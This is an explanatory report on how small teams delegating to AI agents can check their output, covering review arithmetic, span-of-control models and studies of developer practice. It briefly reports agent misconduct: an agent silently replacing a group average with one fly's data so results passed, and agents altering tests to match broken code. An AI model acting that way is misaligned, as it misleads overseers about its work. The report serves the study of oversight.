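# Human Oversight Capacity in Small Teams That Delegate Heavily to AI Agents

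## Small teams, AI agents and the work of oversight

Human oversight capacity is the amount of AI agents' work that a team can check well enough to find and correct serious errors in time. It became a practical concern when one person or a handful of people could use agents to produce more work than they could read. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes giving 16 agents the task of writing a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code without active human intervention. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) profiles the team behind Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon's cloud division, where effort has moved toward planning and design decisions. The ratio in the headline doesn't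 show how much of the agents' output anyone checked.

Most of the evidence on overseeing agents comes from software development, where agents spread first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent actions on the company's public API. The evidence is therefore skewed toward people who write code and toward work that automated tests can partly check.

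### What an agent does, and what people hand over to it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. Anthropic uses a broader definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how an AI agent works. A person types a goal in ordinary language, and a language model interprets it and turns it into a plan. An action layer then carries out the plan by editing files, running commands and calling on outside services. When a step fails or turns up something unexpected, the model revises the plan and the work continues. The person's intention can get lost both when the model plans and when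 the action layer carries out the plan.

In one case, researchers at a biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used the track of a single fly in place of the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the final numbers fell within the allowed margin, and anyone who checked only the output would have passed the work. The team found the substitution when it reviewed the steps.

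Delegation means giving an agent a goal and leaving it to choose and carry out the steps. That choice separates it from older kinds of automation. Passi and Singh distinguish handing over action from handing over discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, similarly define delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task. They regard the transfer of discretion as unavoidable because an instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves nearly all of the method unstated. They also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of things that go wrong when agents act for people. The failures that users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, not measurements of how often users missed failures, but they suggest that people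 overseeing agents can't rely on serious errors being easy to notice.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes delegation from task decomposition, which is only splitting a job into parts and passing them on. Delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The paper lists features of a task that affect how safely someone can delegate it, including how long it runs, how much effort it takes to verify the result, and whether anyone can undo the effects, as a person can by rewriting a drafted email but not after the agent has sent it.

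### From judging suggestions to supervising runs

Before agents, coding assistants suggested a line or a function at a time. The programmer read each suggestion and accepted, changed or rejected it, so none of the assistant's code entered the program without a person's approval.

An AI agent can take many actions between human instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each instruction led to around 10 actions and about 2,400 words of output, though some led to more than 100 actions. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). These percentages are rough because an AI classifier sorted the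 decisions by reading transcripts, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if a fair number were misclassified.

Most of these stretches of work were short, with a median of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's earlier study. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months to January 2026. Runs of many hours were therefore rare in interactive use at that time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 some developers on Reddit were describing agents that ran "for days without interruption". Forum posts by enthusiasts show how long the longest runs can be, but not how long a typical run is.

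People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience with them. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user switches that off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by the 750th session. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong. It also reports that its own staff came to intervene less per session while their success on their hardest tasks rose. The interpretation is plausible, but interruption counts don't measure how many problems users missed.

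Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use agents on tasks from their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they had supervised the agents. The researchers started from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of "human supervisory control", developed for machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn. The developers' diagrams did not fit it. Most of the teaching now happened in writing the plan, because the agent could act on the plan directly. Judging finished work had become a separate stage from monitoring. The developers also insisted on separating monitoring from a stage the researchers named "Wait", in which the agent runs and the developer attends to something else. Some used the time to plan and start another task, and one watched YouTube.

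Running several agents at once creates work that a single assistant does not. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation, part of Microsoft, who regularly ran agents in parallel, most often in three sessions. These developers had to divide the work so that agents would not make conflicting edits, remember which window belonged to which task, and decide which agent to attend to next. They did not notice when some agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and they struggled to resume tasks after an interruption.

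### Oversight and its four forms

Oversight is the work of directing, watching, checking and, where needed, stopping or correcting what agents do. This definition matters when judging a product or policy, because a pause button or an approval prompt only gives someone an opportunity to intervene. Someone who clicks "approve" on an action they do not understand has not overseen it. Passi and Singh argue that the opportunity to intervene is worth little unless the person also knows what the system can and cannot do, can see what it has done, and has real control over what it does next.

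*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how developers oversee AI agents. The three researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 people for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They counted software as an agent only if it plans and acts on its own toward a user's goal, which excluded tools that just complete a line of code. They found four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts.

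**Control set up in advance** ("a priori control") covers permissions, settings and standing instructions. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another developer had left every setting at its default. Several felt they had little control over the agent, however they configured it.

In **joint planning** ("co-planning"), developers draft a plan with the agent before it carries anything out. They cut the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the central few lines of code themselves to set the direction. They did this to reduce reviewing and repair later. One developer had learned the need for planning when the agent settled a technical question one way and, hours later, settled it differently in another part of the same project.

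**Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent's log or its written reasoning and stopping it if it strays. The developers rarely did this. The researchers suspect the tasks were too short to need it, since by one participant's account an agent typically finished a piece of production work in "a few dozen seconds to a minute".

**Review afterwards** ("post hoc review") took up most of the conversation. It includes reading the changed code, running tests and asking another AI model to judge the result. How much people reviewed depended on the stakes. One participant read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review was laborious because developers were slow to understand code they had not written, and each time the agent fixed something, they felt obliged to reread everything in case it had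 changed other parts. Many took shortcuts, such as treating a passed test as proof that the code was right.

The 17 interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and of the reasons developers give for them, but they cannot show how common each practice is among developers at large. The researchers found participants through professional contacts and referrals, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality rules made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. The participants worked at well-funded companies and hardly had to think about what the agents cost. The interviews also cannot show whether any of the four practices catches errors, because nobody compared the developers' accounts with the code. The practices form a neat sequence partly because the interviewers asked in turn about the time before, during and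 after a run. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that participants distinguished planning from monitoring without prompting.

The finding about monitoring is the one most likely to be out of date, because it rests on tasks that took about a minute. Park and colleagues marked every passage about supervision in 30 Reddit threads from mid-2026. Of the 1,114 passages, 366 concerned review, 73 monitoring and 74 waiting. People may write about review because it annoys them, so the counts reflect complaints and advice as much as behaviour. Still, a different group of developers a year later also had far more to say about checking finished work than about watching the work being done.

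### Three changes that can occur separately

Accounts of small teams with many agents often conflate three changes: fewer people, more output per person, and a larger share of the work done by agents. Each can happen without the others. A firm that lays off half its programmers and ships half as much has fewer people, but its output per person and the share of work done by agents may be unchanged. A team that replaces a slow testing system may produce more per person without using agents. If twelve programmers let agents write the changes they used to write by hand, at the same weekly rate, agents do more of the work but headcount and output stay the same.

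Published figures usually measure only one of these at a time. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed estimated that they used no AI for 6.1% of their coding time and split the rest almost evenly between running one AI session at a time and running several in parallel. These estimates don't show whether their teams had shrunk or were producing more.

The distinction matters because each case strains oversight in a different way. A team that loses people may have no second person left to read a change. If output per person rises but working hours do not, each piece of work gets less attention. When agents write the code, the team can also lose the understanding that comes from writing it. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues described knowing such code only at "surface level". Hiring would supply a second reader in the first case but would help much less in the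 last, since the new colleague would not have written the code either.

In a hypothetical example, a team goes through all of this at once. It starts with twelve people who produce 60 software changes a week. A change is an edit that the team accepts or rejects as a unit, and a colleague reads each one for 15 minutes before it goes in. The team then shrinks to three people, whose agents produce 300 changes a week. An assumed 2% of those changes contain a serious defect, one that would do real damage if it reached users. A real team would not know its own figure and could estimate it only by checking changes.

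Some facts about this team are easy to record, such as the minutes people spend on each change or the number of agents running at once. It is much harder to establish whether a reader understood the change or would have caught the defect in it. What must be true for these three people to oversee their agents' work, and which of those conditions can anyone measure?

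## How much work a team can check

A team's oversight capacity includes only the changes that someone checks properly. The invented team of three could put a reviewer's name beside each of its 300 weekly changes and still check very few of them. Outsiders can see from the name whom to ask about a change, but not whether that person read it. Legal authority to stop an agent doesn't add capacity either, because people still need time to find out when to use it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Dhanorkar and colleagues object that rules of this kind assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice.

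Counts of approvals can mislead, because reviewers can approve more changes if they stop reading them. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that only 16% of pull requests (changes that programmers submit for review) at Anthropic received a substantive review before the company introduced an AI reviewer. Reviewers glanced at many of the others and approved them.

To catch a serious error, a person needs time to look, enough understanding of the work to recognise what is wrong, and usable evidence. In the fruit-fly case the final numbers looked right, and only the record of the agent's steps exposed the substitution. With code, Osmani points out that teams usually discard the agent's reasoning once the change exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct why the agent wrote it that way. The person must also have the power to stop or reverse the work, and the warning must come early enough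 for that to help, for instance before a faulty change reaches users. Extra time doesn't make up for a missing record or a lack of power to stop the work. Time is the easiest of these needs to calculate, though, and it limits how much a team can check even when the other needs are met.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a team produces *N* items a week and a proper check takes *m* minutes. There are *P* people, each with *r* minutes a week for review. The team can check everything only if

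*N* × *m* ≤ *P* × *r*

When the invented team had twelve people, reading its 60 weekly changes at 15 minutes each took 15 hours, or 1.25 hours per person. With three people and 300 changes a week, reading every change takes 75 hours, or 25 hours per person. Each person's reading load rose twentyfold because output rose fivefold while headcount fell to a quarter.

If each of the three can spare eight hours a week for review, together they have 1,440 minutes, enough to read 96 changes properly, or 32% of the total. Spread evenly, the same time gives every change 4.8 minutes. At the assumed defect rate of 2%, an average week's changes contain six serious defects. If the team picks its 96 changes at random, about four of the six will be in changes that nobody read. If it spreads its time evenly, somebody will look at all six, but we can't calculate from these figures how many a reader would notice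 in a third of the time. The team would need ten people, each reviewing for eight hours a week, to read every change properly.

This estimate depends largely on the assumption that a proper check takes 15 minutes. It also assumes that reviewers read the last change of the day as carefully as the first, although attention falls during long stretches of review.

Even a team that satisfies the inequality can find errors too late, because work doesn't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, a change waits on average as long as one review takes if the reviewer is busy half the time, nine times as long at 90% busy, and 99 times as long at 99%. If a review takes 15 minutes on average, those waits are 15 minutes, a little over two hours, and almost 25 working hours. A team therefore needs spare review time to catch errors before they do damage.

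### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

At least one company has ratios comparable to the invented team's extreme numbers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output in several jobs, staff surveys, Slack message patterns, calendars, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

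By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every employee hour. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), explains how these figures were defined. For agent hours, the researchers counted only sessions that employees ran themselves, added the hours of any further agents those sessions started, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. For human hours, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore measures how long agents were running, and an agent hour may contain much more or much less work than a human hour.

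Commits per engineer (sets of edits saved to the shared code) also rose, reaching 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Anthropic had tripled in size within a year and its revenue had risen sharply, so the researchers tried to isolate the effect of the tools. They compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, month by month, and found that code output jumped after adoption. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and may have done so just as they took on projects that required more code.

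Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. That fits the inequality, but if the 80% includes sessions left open overnight, part of the waiting happened while people slept. A waiting agent also produces nothing new to check, so the high figure may partly reflect agents stopping when they should. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

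The researchers also estimated how long each employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They converted tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces, into words at 0.75 words per token and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Reading hours per person per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
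| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The engineering figure corresponds to about 6.4 million words per person, more than anyone could read in the 168 hours of a week. But reading time is a poor measure of checking time. The estimate is too high in one respect, because it includes commands and abandoned drafts that nobody needs to read. However, it also assumes a speed of 250 words a minute, which suits ordinary prose, and reading unfamiliar code or a contract closely enough to find a mistake takes longer.

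Employees responded by building ways to manage the flow. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Meta-work covers writing reusable instructions for agents, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. The figures are approximate because an automated classifier labelled a sample of 2,000 sessions from one-line summaries, and they measure shares of sessions rather than working hours. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone, and some staff had set up an agent to sort other agents' requests. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. Meetings and meta-work may both improve oversight, but they also take time that people could spend on review.

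The study provides less evidence on whether people caught errors. The researchers compared agent-written code with code the same engineer wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They measured how much of the code engineers deleted within 90 days, how much they removed to fix bugs, and how often they reversed a change outright. According to Dominguez's summary in *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026), engineers removed or reversed agent-written code at the same rate as their own. That is reassuring about the average quality of agents' code, but engineers remove a fault only after somebody notices it, so the comparison can't show how many faults went unnoticed. If there is much more code, the same rate also means more faults in total.

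Anthropic is an unusual place to measure this because its employees make the product they are using, they are under pressure to use it for everything, and the company benefits commercially when agents look productive. It published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. Still, the study shows that a company can keep working when its agents write more than its engineers could possibly read.

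### What happens to the review queue

A team that can't read everything either lets changes wait or accepts some of them unread. Records from other companies show both. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), from Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, covers two years of activity by 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. The average pull request was 51% larger when teams used AI heavily than when they used it little. The rate at which developers merged pull requests, meaning accepted them into the shared code, rose by 16.2%. Multiplied together, these figures imply roughly 75% more code to read.

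Waiting times grew far more than that. According to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%. These are elapsed times, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers read more carefully. The queue model predicts a very large rise in waiting from a moderate rise in load when reviewers are already close to their limit.

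Merges with no review rose by 31.3% in the Faros data. Osmani finds this the hardest of the Faros figures to dismiss, and thinks reviewers couldn't keep up rather than that anyone decided to stop reviewing. That is plausible, but the records show only that the reviews did not happen, and some teams may have chosen to merge low-risk changes without review.

Faros also found 28% more bugs and 242.7% more production incidents (failures in software already in use) per pull request. The company sells a product to people worried about such numbers, and it did not assign teams to levels of AI adoption at random, so teams that adopted AI heavily may have changed in other ways over the same period. Still, DORA, Google's long-running research programme on software delivery, reached a similar but milder conclusion, which Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises as better throughput but often less stability.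 DORA published a further report in May 2026 on the return on investment in AI. *DORA 2026*, a blog post by Kodus, which sells code review tools, lists the extra effort of reviewing AI-generated code among the report's reasons for an early dip in productivity.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding that agent-written code fared no worse than hand-written code. Anthropic compared the two kinds of code within the same teams, while Faros compared whole teams at different levels of AI use. If reviewers are overloaded, they scrutinize all code less, including hand-written code. Incidents could then rise for both kinds of code, with no gap between them.

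More recent data suggest that some of these problems are easing, but the backlog of unmerged changes is not. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), a newsletter from the software company CircleCI, draws on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. But since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40% on feature branches, the separate copies where developers prepare changes, compared with 17% on the main version, so teams were starting work faster than they finished it. For oversight, unmerged changes are better than unread changes already in use, as long as nobody clears the backlog by approving it in bulk.

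Counting only merged changes also understates the load, because someone may have to read a change before rejecting it. *N* in the inequality therefore has to include changes that are never merged. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. In a podcast about the results, *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, the company reports that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of those written without AI.

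### What developers do instead of reading everything

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers they interviewed opted for "efficient, not perfect" oversight. Relying on passing tests instead of reading the code saves time, but a test only checks whether the program gives the result the test's author expected in particular cases. A pass, though good evidence about those cases, is weak evidence that the program handles cases nobody thought of. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other researchers who found agent-written patches that passed the tests but were still broken.

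The tests may not be independent of the agent. Osmani warns that an agent can change how a program behaves and then alter the test to match, so the test passes even though the program is broken. He advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. That makes sense for a team that relies on tests instead of reading the code, because a faulty test can hide errors in everything it covers.

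Another shortcut is to check the plan and trust the resulting code. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone with 20 to 30 agents and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, lets agents work from them for hours, and has largely stopped reviewing the code. An automated gate checks each change before it merges, and Chen steps in when an agent gets stuck. This method ensures that one person has understood the purpose of each change, but not that the agent carried out the plan, which the fruit-fly agent failed to do. Chen can also accept risks that a team with many users and an old, tangled codebase can't.

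In the inequality, each shortcut makes *m* smaller. This increases the team's capacity only if the shorter check finds the same serious errors; otherwise, the team has just changed what it counts as a check. A team can test this by reading in full a random sample of changes that passed the shortcut and counting the defects it missed. The invented team could read 20 such changes a week in five hours. With a defect rate of 2%, it would expect to find only one serious defect every two and a half weeks even if the shortcut caught nothing, so a reliable answer would take months.

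### Does unchecked work have to grow?

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, include among their concerns oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". The argument for expecting this can be set out in a few steps:

1. Agents' output grows with the computing power a team buys.
2. The amount of checking grows with the number of people who do it.
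3. Teams can add computing power much faster than they can add people.
4. Therefore the amount of unchecked work grows.

A team does not have to produce as much as the first step describes as possible. It can run fewer agents or make them wait, and it may lose less than the output figures suggest. Osmani cites data from GitClear, a company that analyses code, in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they themselves had been a year earlier. If much of the extra code adds little value, a team could do without some of it and have less to read. However, competition and deadlines put pressure on teams to produce more.

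The argument also depends on a premise that is usually left out, that the human time needed to check each item stays about the same. That time can rise when pull requests get longer or when no person has understood a change before it reaches the reviewer. One developer whom Osmani quotes felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The time can also fall if a team tells its agents to submit small changes, each with a statement of its purpose and proof that the code ran. Measures like these might cut a 15-minute check to ten minutes, which would help the invented team but is still well above the 4.8 minutes it has for each item.

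### When a program checks every step

Mathematics provides a much stronger counterexample. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify a proof line by line. One researcher and dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents repeated this work in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them.

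They used about a third of the 6 billion tokens that the September run had consumed. At the conversion rate in the workforce study, reading those 2 billion tokens would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 working weeks. Nobody had to read them, because agents tested their proofs with Lean's tools and submitted them to a shared store, where an automated grader checked them again. However many mistakes an agent made, none could get into the finished proof unless the checking software was faulty. Verifying each additional line took almost no human time.

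People still had work to do, mostly before the run. Martin and colleagues gave the agents 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. They also supplied the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results that the earlier project had already proved. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what people intended. If someone had typed "greater than 3" for "greater than 2", the agents could have produced a valid proof of a weaker theorem.

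That risk is small for Fermat's theorem because the final statement is short and uses only familiar ideas about whole numbers, so a mathematician can check it in about a minute. A mistake in one of the milestones might have misdirected the agents, but it could not have made a false final theorem pass. Lean lets users add their own assumptions, so someone also has to confirm that the proof uses no extra ones, which Lean can list. In other areas of mathematics, the statement may depend on pages of specialist definitions that a person has to read closely.

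A correct proof also doesn't show that the agents behaved acceptably while they wrote it. Martin and colleagues used separate safeguards for that: they kept each agent in an isolated environment without internet access, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and used another monitor to review the agents' actions afterwards.

Few teams have a checker like Lean. Reid and colleagues call software something of an exception among fields because programs can verify much of the output and errors surface quickly. Even in software, tests cover only some cases, unlike a proof, which covers all of them. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to judge it, and a long-range plan may have no correct answer to compare it with. When a lawyer delegates a contract to agents, a program can confirm that every cross-reference points to a real clause, but not that the contract protects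 the client.

When a program can verify only some of a team's changes, the number the team can check depends on how much human attention the changes still need. Suppose a program can fully verify some of the invented team's 300 changes, and a person then needs one minute per change to confirm that the program checked for the right thing. The other changes still take 15 minutes each. The team can stay within its 1,440 minutes if at least 73% of its changes are verifiable. If output doubles to 600 changes, the share must reach 90%. At 1,440 changes a week, the one-minute checks take all of the team's time, even if a program can verify every change. This limit did not apply to the Fermat project because its people checked one set of statements for the whole proof, however many lines the agents wrote.

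## How many agents one person can supervise

Three agents create as much review work as thirty if they produce the same changes. Yet people usually describe these teams by a ratio, such as one engineer to 50 agents. Writers on management call this the span of control, meaning the number of workers, machines or agents one person supervises, and they have argued about its upper limit since at least the 1920s.

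The number of agents one person can supervise is limited by how many relationships between agents they can keep track of, how many requests they can answer, and how much work they can understand. A supervisor can be well within one of these limits and far past another. For example, fifty agents that work on unrelated tasks and rarely ask for help create few relationships to track and few requests to answer, but someone would still have to understand everything they produce.

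### Counting relationships

Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937), in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, reprinted a well-known attempt to derive the limit by counting, which the management consultant V. A. Graicunas had published in 1933. Graicunas pointed out that supervisors deal with more than individuals. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he can speak to each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He can also speak to Dick with Harry present, or to Harry with Dick present, which makes two more. Then he has to bear in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, for a total of six. With *n* subordinates, the total is

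*n* × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1)

Graicunas also gave a lower count, which includes each group and each pair only once.

| Subordinates | Relationships, highest count | Relationships, lowest count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 222 | 78 |
| 12 | 24,708 | 4,161 |

Graicunas concluded that nobody should supervise more than five people directly and that four was probably better. This limit comes from an assumption, although the table makes it look like a mathematical result. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups, exactly the numbers the formula gives for four subordinates. He also cited the opinions of a general and a business executive, and the finding that most people can hold about six digits in mind at once, which is a very different task from supervising people.

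The count also includes every possible grouping, even of people who never meet, and weights them all equally because Graicunas had no way to compare the groupings' importance.

His exceptions are more useful than his formula. He exempted routine work and allowed a supervisor more subordinates when their jobs don't affect one another. For example, a British general commanding an infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. The number of relationships a supervisor has to follow therefore depends on how the work is divided.

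The same is true of agents. Ten agents working on unrelated programs give their supervisor no links to track, while ten agents editing the same program form 45 pairs in which one agent could undo the other's work. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten split into separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and choosing it raised scores by up to 13 points. The study measured the agents' performance rather than the load on a supervisor, so the result shows only that the number of agents is a poor description of a team.

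### Answering requests

A more useful model starts from the questions that workers bring to their manager. The economist Luis Garicano proposed it in 2000, and *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews the research that grew out of it. In the model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to a manager, who specialises in the rare ones. This saves the manager's time because the most common problems never reach them.

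The manager's time then sets the span. Let *p* be the share of tasks that raise a question. Let *h* be the time one answer takes, as a fraction of the time the manager has available while a worker gets through one task. The largest possible span is

1 / (*h* × *p*)

Suppose each agent in the invented team finishes ten changes a week and asks a question about 20% of them, and each question takes six minutes to answer. A person with eight hours a week for questions has 48 minutes for each change that one agent finishes, so *h* is 6/48, or 0.125. The span is 1 / (0.125 × 0.2), or 40 agents. Dividing the eight hours by the 12 minutes a week that each agent's questions take also gives 40.

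The formula explains why capable workers allow larger teams. If agents ask about 10% of their changes instead of 20%, one person can serve 80 of them. Studies of people provide some evidence for the theory. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite one of American law firms, which found that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams, as the model predicts.

But *h* may rise above six minutes. As agents learn to handle the easy problems, the questions that still reach a person are likely to be the hard ones. If the agents ask half as often but each answer takes 12 minutes, the span is still 40. Requests that all sound equally urgent, like those the Anthropic engineer complained about, also raise *h*, because the person has to work out which ones matter.

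A span of 40 also assumes that the person answers questions for all eight hours without a pause. In the review queue model, waits grow quickly when someone is that busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Capping the person's busy time at 70% would reduce the span from 40 agents to 28.

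### How long a machine can be left alone

Robotics researchers have asked how long an operator can safely ignore a machine. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this its neglect time: how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The operator then needs some time to put it back on course, the interaction time. From these two quantities they estimate fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working:

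fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Suppose an agent works usefully for 40 minutes and then needs eight minutes of someone's attention. While it works, the person can attend to five other agents for eight minutes each. By then the first agent needs attention again, so the person can keep six agents going.

Cummings and Mitchell, who studied drones, objected that this estimate is too optimistic because a machine often has to wait for help. The operator may be busy with another machine or may not have noticed the problem. Their version adds the waiting time to the interaction time:

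fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If waiting and regaining context add 12 minutes to the eight minutes of attention, the number of agents that one person can supervise falls from six (40/8 + 1) to three (40/20 + 1).

Whether that answer is right depends on how the 12 minutes are spent. If the person spends them remembering what the agent was doing, each agent takes up 20 minutes of their time, and three is the limit. If the agent spends them waiting in a queue, it takes up only eight minutes of the person's time, and the formula lowers the span because the agent is idle. That makes sense for a drone, which can fly into danger while it waits, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually does no harm until somebody answers. For software teams, then, the time people need to remember what an agent was doing matters more than the time agents spend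 in the queue.

Cummings and Mitchell could not separately measure how long an operator took to understand a drone's situation again, because their software recorded which drone the operator was working on but not when the operator regained that understanding. They present their formula as an upper bound, not a prediction of how many machines someone can actually control.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean that a person gets more done. Olsen and Goodrich note that an operator can ignore a robot for longer if it moves more slowly. If one agent finishes a task in 40 minutes and another takes 80, and each then needs eight minutes of attention, the faster agent has a fan-out of six and the slower one 11. But six fast agents and 11 slow ones both complete one task every eight minutes, because the person can't handle them any faster.

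Longer runs can also produce more work to check. If an agent does twice as much work in its 80 minutes and the person needs 16 minutes to check it, the fan-out is back to six. As in the review arithmetic, the attention each piece of work needs still limits how much one person can supervise.

How long an agent can run is also different from how long someone should leave it alone. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* relates the number of robots to activity time, the period in which a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. A robot may be able to keep going for much longer than its operator would want to ignore it. The developers on Reddit whose agents ran for days were describing activity time, and their posts don't show that nobody needed to check on the agents in the meantime.

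The usual ways of measuring fan-out also don't show whether the operator notices mistakes. Olsen and Goodrich describe two methods. In one, researchers add robots until the group's performance stops improving. In the other, they give an operator more robots than anyone could use and count how many are working effectively at a given moment. Both methods show how many machines a person can keep productive, so a team could score well on either while finishing a great deal of faulty work.

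### Understanding the work

These limits can be far apart, as they are for the invented team. If each agent finishes ten changes a week, the team's 300 weekly changes come from 30 agents, and each of the three people supervises ten. Each person spends two hours a week answering their agents' questions but would need 25 hours to read all the agents' changes.

With eight hours a week to answer questions and another eight to read work, one person could answer questions from 40 agents but read the work of only about three. Someone supervising ten agents would feel little pressure because they could answer every question promptly, but they would leave about two-thirds of the changes unread. We can therefore learn very little about oversight from a ratio such as one person to 50 agents unless we know whether the team based it on answering questions or reading work.

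Economic theory doesn't provide a single number either. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a designer who chooses how many agents to employ and how to reward them. When conditions such as uncertainty change, the designer's best response is to change the size of the team and leave the rewards alone. The model supports the idea that the right span varies with the work. It can't be used to calculate a span for a human supervisor, because its agents are identical and respond to rewards and penalties, and its supervisor is another AI agent.

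### Supervisors at two airlines

Research on human teams gives some idea of what supervisors lose when they oversee more people. In the 1990s, many managers and academics believed that companies could give workers more freedom by removing supervisors. In *Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership*, Gittell describes testing a version of this idea by observing airline staff prepare flights for departure. She expected airlines with well-coordinated staff to need fewer supervisors, but found the opposite. Groups with more supervisors per worker had better quality, faster aircraft turnaround and higher productivity.

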